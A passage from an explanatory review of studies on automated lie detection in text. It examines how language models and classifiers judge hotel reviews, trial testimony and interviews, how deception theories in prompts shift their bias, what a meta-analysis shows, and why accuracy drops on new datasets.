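| Filler words, acquaintances | 61% (28) | 50% (4) | 100% (1) |
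| Justification, trial clips | 43% (23) | 100% (7) | 86% (7) |
| Justification, acquaintances | 69% (13) | 63% (8) | 100% (3) |
| Justification, hotel reviews | 42% (27) | not reported | not reported |

(The paper's text says that Gemma was right about six of the seven trial clips where it cited justification, not all seven.)

Many of these counts are too small to mean much. The largest is for LLaMA, which mentioned detail in its explanations for 1,091 of the 1,600 hotel reviews. It judged 65% of those correctly, only slightly above its 61% accuracy on all the reviews when it gave its verdict before explaining it.

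Miah and colleagues read 86 of these explanations, chosen at random. In 67 cases, LLaMA labelled the review fake because it lacked detail, and 13 of those reviews were real. In the other 19, it labelled the review real because it was detailed, and seven of those were fake. One fake review mentioned a walk to Michigan Avenue, the hotel's Pump Room restaurant and a lost reservation, all details that a writer can easily make up or find online.

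LLaMA did well on the trial clips when it cited filler words such as "um", which fits the theory that lying takes mental effort. But honest people hesitate too, and one model labelled a truthful witness deceptive partly because of phrases such as "you know" and "I don't know who told me that".

The models treated justification, meaning an attempt to explain oneself or an indirect answer, as a sign of lying. When LLaMA cited justification on the trial clips and hotel reviews, it was wrong more often than right. Witnesses often have to explain what they did, so an explanation is weak evidence of deception.

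Miah and colleagues don't give figures for emotion, but in their examples, models use it inconsistently. A model called a real hotel review fake because its excitement about a surprise seemed untypical of a genuine review. In another example, a model counted a lack of emotion against a speaker who said an ex-girlfriend hadn't turned up for a trip, and the speaker was lying.

Velutharambath and colleagues studied Mistral 7B's errors by having the model summarise each of its reasons in a short phrase, then grouping the phrases by meaning. When Mistral labelled a lie as honest, it most often cited an honest tone, emotional expression or a consistent account. With opinions, it often treated a stated personal belief as evidence that the writer held it. It also labelled many honest single sentences as deceptive because of supposed contradictions, although one sentence leaves little room for any.

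A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Miah and colleagues print two explanations in which the model describes the speaker as showing no hesitation, but one transcript contains "um" twice and the other has a "hm" and a false start. The model classified both speakers as truthful, and was wrong about the one who said "um".

Miah and colleagues prefer explanations written after the verdict, partly because they are easier to trace to particular cues. For one trial clip, a model listed points on both sides when it reasoned first, but argued only that the speaker was deceptive when it gave its verdict first. The second explanation is clearer, but it isn't necessarily a more accurate account of how the model reached its verdict, because a model that has already written "deceptive" will tend to continue with text that supports it. A better way to test whether a cue matters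 is to change it, for example by deleting every "um" from a transcript, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Seven theories of deception

Markowitz and Levine tested whether psychological theories help models detect lies. They asked a leading proponent of each of seven theories for up to ten important works. They themselves chose the works for three theories whose proponents declined or couldn't be reached. A program split the 50 sources into 5,808 passages, stored separately for each theory.

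For each statement, the program searched one theory's passages by keyword and by meaning, merged the two rankings, and put the top six passages in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged 700 statements from five datasets under each of seven theories, once with the passages and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

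The passages didn't improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The share of statements judged true fell slightly, from 59.7% to 57.0%. One possible reason the passages didn't help is that searching for academic text that resembles a hotel review doesn't necessarily find the most useful advice on judging one. The prompts without passages also described a theory, so the study doesn't show whether prompts that describe a theory work better than a neutral prompt.

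The next table combines the results with and without passages.

| Theory | Main idea | Judged true | Truths accepted | Lies caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that others could check | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are more detailed and complex | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| Leakage | Hidden emotions show in the face and behaviour | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 53.2% |
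| Four-factor theory | Lying causes arousal, emotion, mental effort and attempts at self-control | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 53.2% |
| Interpersonal deception | Liars manage information and adapt to the other person | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 50.9% |
| Information manipulation | Liars secretly break the norms of conversation, mostly by leaving things out | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% | 52.7% |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest and presume that others are | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% |

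The share of statements the models judged true varied by 56 percentage points between deception theories, while accuracy varied by only 8. With truth-default theory, the models caught only one lie in eight but still had the second-highest accuracy, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. Judging every statement true would have given 59.4% accuracy, higher than with any of the theories.

The next table shows accuracy on each dataset, first without passages and then with them.

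| Theory | Hotel reviews | Acquaintances | Trial clips | Cheating, answers only | Cheating, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 72% / 66% | 52% / 51% | 62% / 60% | 32% / 30% | 54% / 56% |
| Details and complications | 71% / 66% | 52% / 53% | 56% / 59% | 51% / 48% | 70% / 69% |
| Leakage | 63% / 62% | 53% / 54% | 64% / 62% | 33% / 36% | 36% / 42% |
| Four-factor theory | 61% / 64% | 52% / 53% | 63% / 60% | 39% / 37% | 36% / 43% |
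| Interpersonal deception | 57% / 58% | 52% / 52% | 61% / 61% | 32% / 29% | 43% / 42% |
| Information manipulation | 56% / 53% | 52% / 52% | 62% / 62% | 38% / 49% | 44% / 54% |
| Truth-default theory | 52% / 53% | 51% / 50% | 59% / 58% | 74% / 74% | 69% / 71% |
| Always answering "true" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 84% | 93% |

Markowitz and Levine suggest that theories about wording suit text better than theories about faces or nervousness. The two theories about detail did have the highest accuracy on hotel reviews. But on the trial clips without passages, leakage theory had the highest accuracy, classifying about ten more clips correctly than the details-and-complications theory, which had the lowest. This result is also hard to reconcile with LLaMA's 86% accuracy on trial clips when it cited detail.

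They also note that interpersonal deception theory, which is about how liars interact with others, did better on cheating interviews that included the interviewer's questions. Without passages, its accuracy was 11 points higher with the questions than with the students' answers alone. But accuracy rose more for two other approaches, by 19 points for details and complications and by 21 for the verifiability approach, so the improvement is poor evidence for interpersonal deception theory in particular.

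The large differences on hotel reviews seem to be mostly due to bias. Without passages, the verifiability prompt led the models to accept 79% of real reviews and catch 65% of fakes. With the interpersonal deception prompt, they accepted 99% and caught 16%. Under the signal-detection model, an unbiased judge of the same ability would be right about 72% of the time with the first prompt and 75% with the second. For all seven theories, the figure is between 67% and 75%. These estimates are rough because they combine four models, and because a few errors can change them a lot when a model accepts nearly every real review. Still, the models apparently had much the same ability whichever theory the prompt described, and the theories about detail scored highest because they offset the usual tendency to believe reviews. Asking each model for a probability and choosing a suitable cut-off on labelled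 reviews might work as well.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was statistically significantly more accurate than each of the other three models. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the share of statements they judged true. The significance tests treat every judgment as independent, but the four models together judged each statement 56 times, so the tests probably overstate how certain it is that these differences would hold for new statements.

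Markowitz and Levine also counted words in the models' explanations. When prompted with the two theories about detail, the models used more words associated with working through a problem, such as "because" and "know". The researchers suggest that greater effort may be linked to better judgments. A simpler explanation is that a prompt about details leads a model to discuss what the speaker knew and why, whether or not it reasons more.

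## Why results differ: labels, data sources and training

Most of the lie detectors that researchers have tested on text are classifiers trained on labelled statements, and don't use prompts. Loconte and colleagues' October 2026 meta-analysis combines the results of 3,653 text classifiers from 161 of the 289 reports in their review. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). A few of the reports tested large language models, so the analysis also allows a rough comparison with simpler methods.

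### What the average means

To make results from balanced and unbalanced datasets comparable, Loconte and colleagues estimated how accuracy depends on m, the share of statements in the larger class:

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = 1.07 + 1.40 × (m − 0.5)

In a balanced dataset, m is 0.5, so the last term is zero and the formula gives 74.4%. If 60% of the statements belong to one class, it gives 77.0%. According to the formula, once the larger class makes up more than about 82% of a dataset, the average classifier does worse than always choosing that class.

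Results from the same report or dataset tend to be similar, and the analysis accounts for this. Otherwise, a report with a hundred classifiers would have far more influence than a report with one.

The confidence interval is narrow because it describes only the average, and individual results vary much more. On the formula's scale, the variance is 0.29 between datasets and 0.55 between reports. If these differences follow a bell curve, about half of the results on balanced datasets should fall between 61% and 84%, and 95% of them between 33% and 95%. The average therefore poorly predicts how well a particular classifier will do on a particular kind of lie.

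### Labels and data sources

Loconte and colleagues ran a second analysis with more characteristics of each study to find out what affects accuracy. The table shows the predicted accuracy for the main categories, averaged over the mix of studies in the sample. "Found" data means texts that already existed, such as posts on a website.

| Characteristic | Category | Reports | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
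| Labels | Checkable | 21 | 82.2% |
| | Based on instructions to participants | 93 | 87.9% |
| | Inferred from plausible evidence, such as verdicts | 39 | 77.0% |
| | Inferred from weak evidence, such as readers' impressions | 32 | 12.8% |
| Data source | Offline experiment | 21 | 62.0% |
| | Online experiment | 26 | 80.5% |
| | Online quasi-experiment | 57 | 84.7% |
| | Found offline | 42 | 75.4% |
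| | Found online | 33 | 83.1% |
| Text representation | Linguistic features, such as pronoun counts | 72 | 78.0% |
| | Word frequencies | 77 | 81.1% |
| | Embeddings (vectors that capture meaning) | 70 | 79.5% |
| | Combinations of these | 52 | 81.9% |
| Model | Simple statistical models | 116 | 79.9% |
| | Transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa | 31 | 83.4% |
| | Large language models | 12 | 78.7% |
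| Test data | Same dataset, by cross-validation | 100 | 81.1% |
| | A different dataset | 30 | 76.4% |

Only 12.5% of the reports in the full review had checkable labels. Classifiers scored almost 6 points higher with labels based on instructions than with checkable ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that instructing people to lie may separate truths from lies more cleanly.

The hotel reviews in OpSpam may be another reason for the higher accuracy. The median dataset from an online quasi-experiment (a study without full random assignment) has 1,600 statements, exactly the size of OpSpam, so OpSpam probably dominates that category. Workers wrote its fake reviews by following instructions. If Loconte and colleagues classed its labels as instruction-based, the data-origin confound would account for some of the higher accuracy.

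The 12.8% accuracy for weakly inferred labels can't be realistic, because reversing such a detector's answers would make it right about 87% of the time. Random errors in the labels can't explain the figure either, because they move accuracy towards 50%. Loconte and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable because these labels occur almost only in data found online. The category for weak labels contains 297 classifiers and the one for data found online contains 300, so the two cover nearly the same studies. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source, which makes the 83.1% for data found online just as doubtful.

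Adding characteristics to an analysis like this normally reduces the unexplained variance between datasets, but here it rose from 0.29 to 2.73, which is another sign of a problem with the analysis. The estimates for labels and data sources depend heavily on comparisons between datasets, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a researcher changed only the labels or only the source.

The comparison between online and offline experiments is a little easier to interpret, because researchers asked people to lie or tell the truth in both. Classifiers did 18.5 points better on statements from online experiments. Loconte and colleagues think larger training sets may explain this, since the median was 1,031 statements for online experiments and 277 for offline ones. But people usually type their statements in online experiments and often speak them in offline ones, which may also affect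 how easy the lies are to detect. Researchers could test whether size is the reason by training classifiers on random samples of 277 statements from the online datasets.

### The same few datasets

More than half of the reports (162) reanalysed existing data, while 99 collected their own. OpSpam appears in 74 reports (25.6%) and the courtroom clips in 24 (8.3%). A third collection, used in 21 reports, contains honest reviews by customers and fake ones by crowd workers and hotel or business employees, so it has much the same confound as OpSpam.

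Reusing a dataset makes methods easier to compare, but it can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose dozens of teams test their ideas on the same 1,600 hotel reviews and mostly publish the ones that work. Even if each team keeps its training and test data apart, publication will partly select methods that happen to suit these reviews.

Fake reviews are the topic of 120 reports, or 41.5%. (The paper's discussion of limitations says that it excluded research on fake reviews, which must be a mistake.) The next most common topic, accounts of past events, has only 46 reports. Just five are about cheating on a test and three about personal feelings. The average of 74.4% therefore includes far more evidence about reviews than about the interviews in which people might be most tempted to use a lie detector.

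### Model type or training method

Compared with simple statistical models, the large language models scored 1.2 points lower and transformers such as BERT scored 3.5 points higher. Loconte and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support assuming that larger or newer models detect lies better. That is a fair reading of the studies they had, but those studies provide little evidence about how capable the largest models are.

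The main problem is that the types of model also differ in how they were trained. Researchers usually fine-tune models like BERT on labelled statements from the task, whereas most of the large language models in the analysis received only a prompt. The comparison is therefore partly between models given hundreds of labelled lies and models given a handful or none.

The tests by Miah and colleagues better separate the effects of training and model size. Gemma 2 9B is many times larger than RoBERTa, but after fine-tuning, the two scored within about 2 points of each other on the trial clips, the statements about acquaintances, the hotel reviews and the phone reviews. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's accuracy 3 to 26 points above its best prompted score. So on these datasets, training mattered much more than size.

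The evidence on large language models is also limited. It comes from 12 reports, which contributed 511 classifiers, or about 43 each, compared with about nine per report for the transformers. Loconte and colleagues included every result from each report, not just the best, to avoid selecting lucky scores. But a report that tries many prompts, some deliberately simple, will lower the average for large language models even if its best prompt works well.

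The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the analysis accounts for differences between reports and between datasets, but not for differences between classifiers in the same report beyond the listed characteristics. With wider margins, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be indistinguishable from zero.

The models are also old. The main literature search took place in March 2025, and a second search in January 2026 covered the rest of 2025 but omitted one of the seven databases. Models released in 2026 therefore could not be included, and the category of large language models goes back to FLAN-T5, a fairly small Google model that researchers fine-tuned in 2023.

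Fine-tuned models still have an advantage in benchmarks from 2026, but it is less general than reported. Samaradiwakara and colleagues write that fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones on six of their seven datasets, but the lead is clear on only four. The other two contain political claims and news articles. On the 12,791 short political claims, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 64.3% when given examples and prompted to reason before answering, compared with 63.7% for the best fine-tuned model. On the news articles, the best prompted and fine-tuned models both scored 67.3%. The labels in both datasets record whether a claim is true, not whether its author believed it, so a prompted model can use what it knows about the world, which helps less with a stranger's account of a hotel stay.

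How a program represents text made little difference to accuracy. Embeddings were 1.5 points more accurate than counts of linguistic features, and word frequencies did slightly better than embeddings. But the embeddings category includes both fine-tuned transformers and prompted language models, so this comparison has the same problem as the comparison between model types.

### Lies inside true accounts

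The kind of lie may affect accuracy as much as the kind of model does, but the meta-analysis doesn't include it among the characteristics it examines. Including it would be hard because most of the reports studied plain fabrication and only five studied embedded lies, in which someone changes part of a true account.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, collected 2,088 accounts to study lies of this kind. Participants read a list of events, such as a car accident, a speeding fine or the end of a relationship, and marked those they had experienced. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the marked events, and those who had marked none chose another memorable event. Each participant then wrote a true account and a deceptive one, in random order. The deceptive account had to be about the same event and serve a purpose. For example, somebody with a speeding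 fine had to pretend that another person was driving. Participants then marked the false parts themselves.

About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was true, and many of the false details were things the writer had really experienced at another time. The true and deceptive versions differed little in wording. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B classified 64% of the accounts correctly.

This test is demanding because the same person wrote both accounts of the same event, so recognising the writer or the topic doesn't help. The lies are also more realistic than wholly invented stories. People who inflate their experience in a job interview, for example, don't usually invent their entire career.

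### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, tested whether FLAN-T5 trained on one kind of lie could detect others, as it should if lying leaves the same traces everywhere. The statements were opinions on subjects such as abortion, accounts of real or invented past events, and real or invented plans. The model's accuracy depended on which kind it was trained on. For comparison, the table includes a simple word-count classifier trained on the same kind of statement.

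| Statements | Word counts, same kind | FLAN-T5, same kind | FLAN-T5, other two kinds | FLAN-T5, all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions (2,500) | 76.2% | 82.6% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| Past events (5,506) | 57.6% | 80.6% | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Plans (1,640) | 67.1% | 71.5% | 55.7% | 72.3% |

FLAN-T5 did well on each kind of statement when its training included that kind, and poorly when it didn't. The researchers describe the results in the fourth column as chance. That is right for opinions, but on the 5,506 accounts of past events the model scored above 51.3%, which guessing would rarely do. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to past events, and perhaps to plans, but too little to be of practical use.

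Differences in the wording of the statements may explain this. When describing past events or plans, honest people used more concrete words than liars and referred to themselves less. Both patterns reversed when people gave opinions. A model trained on past events and plans would therefore learn at least two rules that are wrong for opinions, the category on which FLAN-T5 did worst.

A simple calculation shows how two kinds of lie can be equally easy to detect and yet have nothing useful in common. Suppose a classifier uses two independent cues, and each follows bell curves of the same width for truths and lies. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the averages for truths and lies, measured in standard deviations. If the classifier gives the cues weights w₁ and w₂ and puts its dividing line in the ideal place, then

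accuracy = Φ( (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / (2√(w₁² + w₂²)) )

where Φ is the same function as in the earlier calculations. For lies about past events, say that d₁ is 0.8 and d₂ is 0.6. The best weights are then also 0.8 and 0.6, and accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%. For opinions, say that d₁ is 0.6 and d₂ is −0.8, because the second cue has reversed. A classifier trained on opinions would also reach 69%. But the one trained on past events would get 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, which means an accuracy of 50%.

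FLAN-T5 lost almost nothing when it trained on all three kinds of lie together, as the last column of the table shows. Loconte and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can generalise, but it may have learned three separate rules, in which case it would still fail on a fourth kind of lie. In the example above, the best single set of weights for both kinds of lie would reach only 64% on each. A classifier could keep its 69% on both only by telling the two kinds apart and applying different weights to each.

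### How much difference a new dataset makes

Accuracy can drop on new data even when the lies are similar. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, had people write about real or invented plans for the weekend. Their classifiers were right about more than 80% of the participants in the first experiment, but only 63% in a second experiment with new participants and nearly the same task. The first result was probably too high because the classifiers had partly learned the quirks of one sample.

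Liars in both experiments mentioned more people and places than honest participants did, whereas Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger found more names in the honest plans in their collection. They also found that honest plans were longer, but in the FLAN-T5 study honest plans were shorter, averaging 47 words compared with 54 for deceptive ones. The two differences in length are almost the same size, so if both teams used the same collection, one of them may have reversed the labels.

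In the meta-analysis, testing on a different dataset lowered predicted accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with a drop of 16 to 33 points for FLAN-T5. The smaller figure is an average that includes tests on similar material, such as another set of hotel reviews, where a classifier can do well, and tests on a new kind of lie, where it may do no better than chance. About a quarter of the 6,136 classifiers in the full review were tested on a different dataset of either kind.

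Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) ran a more systematic comparison in *UNIDECOR*. They put 14 English datasets into one format, trained RoBERTa on each in turn, and tested it on all the others. The datasets include the hotel reviews, trial clips, statements about acquaintances and Diplomacy messages described above. RoBERTa mostly did better on the dataset it had trained on. They report that it also did comparatively well when the training and test data were similar, for example when both were reviews.

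Their best-known example doesn't show that the model learned to recognise fake reviews in general. After training on OpSpam, RoBERTa had an F1 score for lies of 0.76 on another collection of hotel and product reviews. When it was trained on that collection and tested on OpSpam, it scored 0.66. Neither score beats labelling every review a lie, which would score 0.67 on OpSpam, where half of the reviews are fake, and 0.82 on the other collection, if about 70% of its reviews are fake, as the paper's description implies. (The paper's table of datasets gives the opposite split, apparently by mistake.)

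Unequal classes caused the opposite problem in the games. On the Diplomacy messages and on posts from online games of Mafia, RoBERTa's F1 on lies was 0 even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Its accuracy was 95% on Diplomacy and 77% on Mafia, which is what it would get by labelling everything true. Some of the failures to transfer between datasets in this comparison may therefore come from a model learning how common lies were in its training data, and balanced samples would give a fairer test.

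Newer systems haven't solved the problem, although the recent tests use video and sound as well as words. *DeceptionX* (2026) reports 56.4% on the statements about acquaintances after training on two other datasets, where guessing on those statements would usually score no more than 55.5%. *DecepGPT* includes a test with game shows from the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria. A model trained on one country's show was right 57.7% of the time on another's, a relative drop of 4.9%. The drop is small mainly because accuracy within a country was only about 61%, which left little room for it to fall.

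Samaradiwakara and colleagues warn that a model trained on reviews would do much worse on legal testimony. This is likely, but they base the warning on earlier research rather than their own tests, in which they trained and tested on each dataset separately. Classifiers also become less accurate when a language model has reworded the lies, as Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*.

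### Whether accuracy has a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy in detecting lies from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which current research practices are unlikely to raise. Their main evidence is that different methods have similar average accuracy. Text classifiers average 74.4%, and people who score statements against checklists, for example by counting sensory details, average about 70%. Accuracy is about 71% with interviews that make lying more mentally demanding, compared with 56% with standard interviews. The researchers add that newer, more complex models have not done much better than simple ones.

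The formula at the start of this section gives 74.4% for balanced datasets, but this is an average rather than an upper limit, so about half of the results should be higher. The average also depends on the analysis. The second analysis, which includes labels, sources and model types, predicts 79.4% for balanced classes, which is outside the proposed range.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because each average covers different statements. Many studies of the checklist methods also fitted and scored their method on the same data, which makes it look more accurate. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put the maximum accuracy from combining several cues at 67.9%. Their own average is higher, so at least one estimate of the maximum has been too low.

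The meta-analysis also doesn't directly test whether accuracy has stopped improving, since publication year isn't among the characteristics it examined. OpSpam would be a poor dataset for measuring improvement anyway, because a simple program correctly classified nearly 90% of its positive reviews in 2011, which left little room for later models to do better.

High scores aren't necessarily evidence against a ceiling on lie detection. If a classifier reaches 92% on hotel reviews partly by recognising where they came from, its score can exceed whatever limit applies to detecting lies. Philosophy bear's reported 94% on pairs of statements about acquaintances isn't conclusive either, because the program was given labelled statements by the same speaker for comparison. FLAN-T5's 82.6% on single opinions is a better counterexample, because no participant appeared in both its training and test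 data, and the same people wrote the truths and the lies. Even so, opinions in that collection may have peculiarities that other opinions lack.

Wrong labels could also produce something that looks like a ceiling. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a detector with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A measured accuracy of 74.4% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 81% if a tenth of the labels were wrong, and about 91% if a fifth were. Nobody knows the real share of wrong labels, and it surely differs between datasets. Seven in eight reports lack labels that anyone can check, so it is hard to say whether the language liars use or the data limits accuracy.

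A single limit on accuracy also seems unlikely to apply to every kind of lie. No method has clearly beaten chance on DeFaBel's arguments. Accuracy on embedded lies has so far reached 64%, so 75% would be a large improvement. When the judge has a document that contradicts the lie, the lie might be detectable almost every time.

Loconte and colleagues propose combining datasets into one large multilingual collection and fine-tuning a model on all of it, hoping it will learn cues that hold for many kinds of lie. The FLAN-T5 results show that such a model could do well on a mixed test set by learning a separate rule for each source. Researchers would therefore need to test it on kinds of lie left out of its training entirely, preferably using statements collected after the model was finished.
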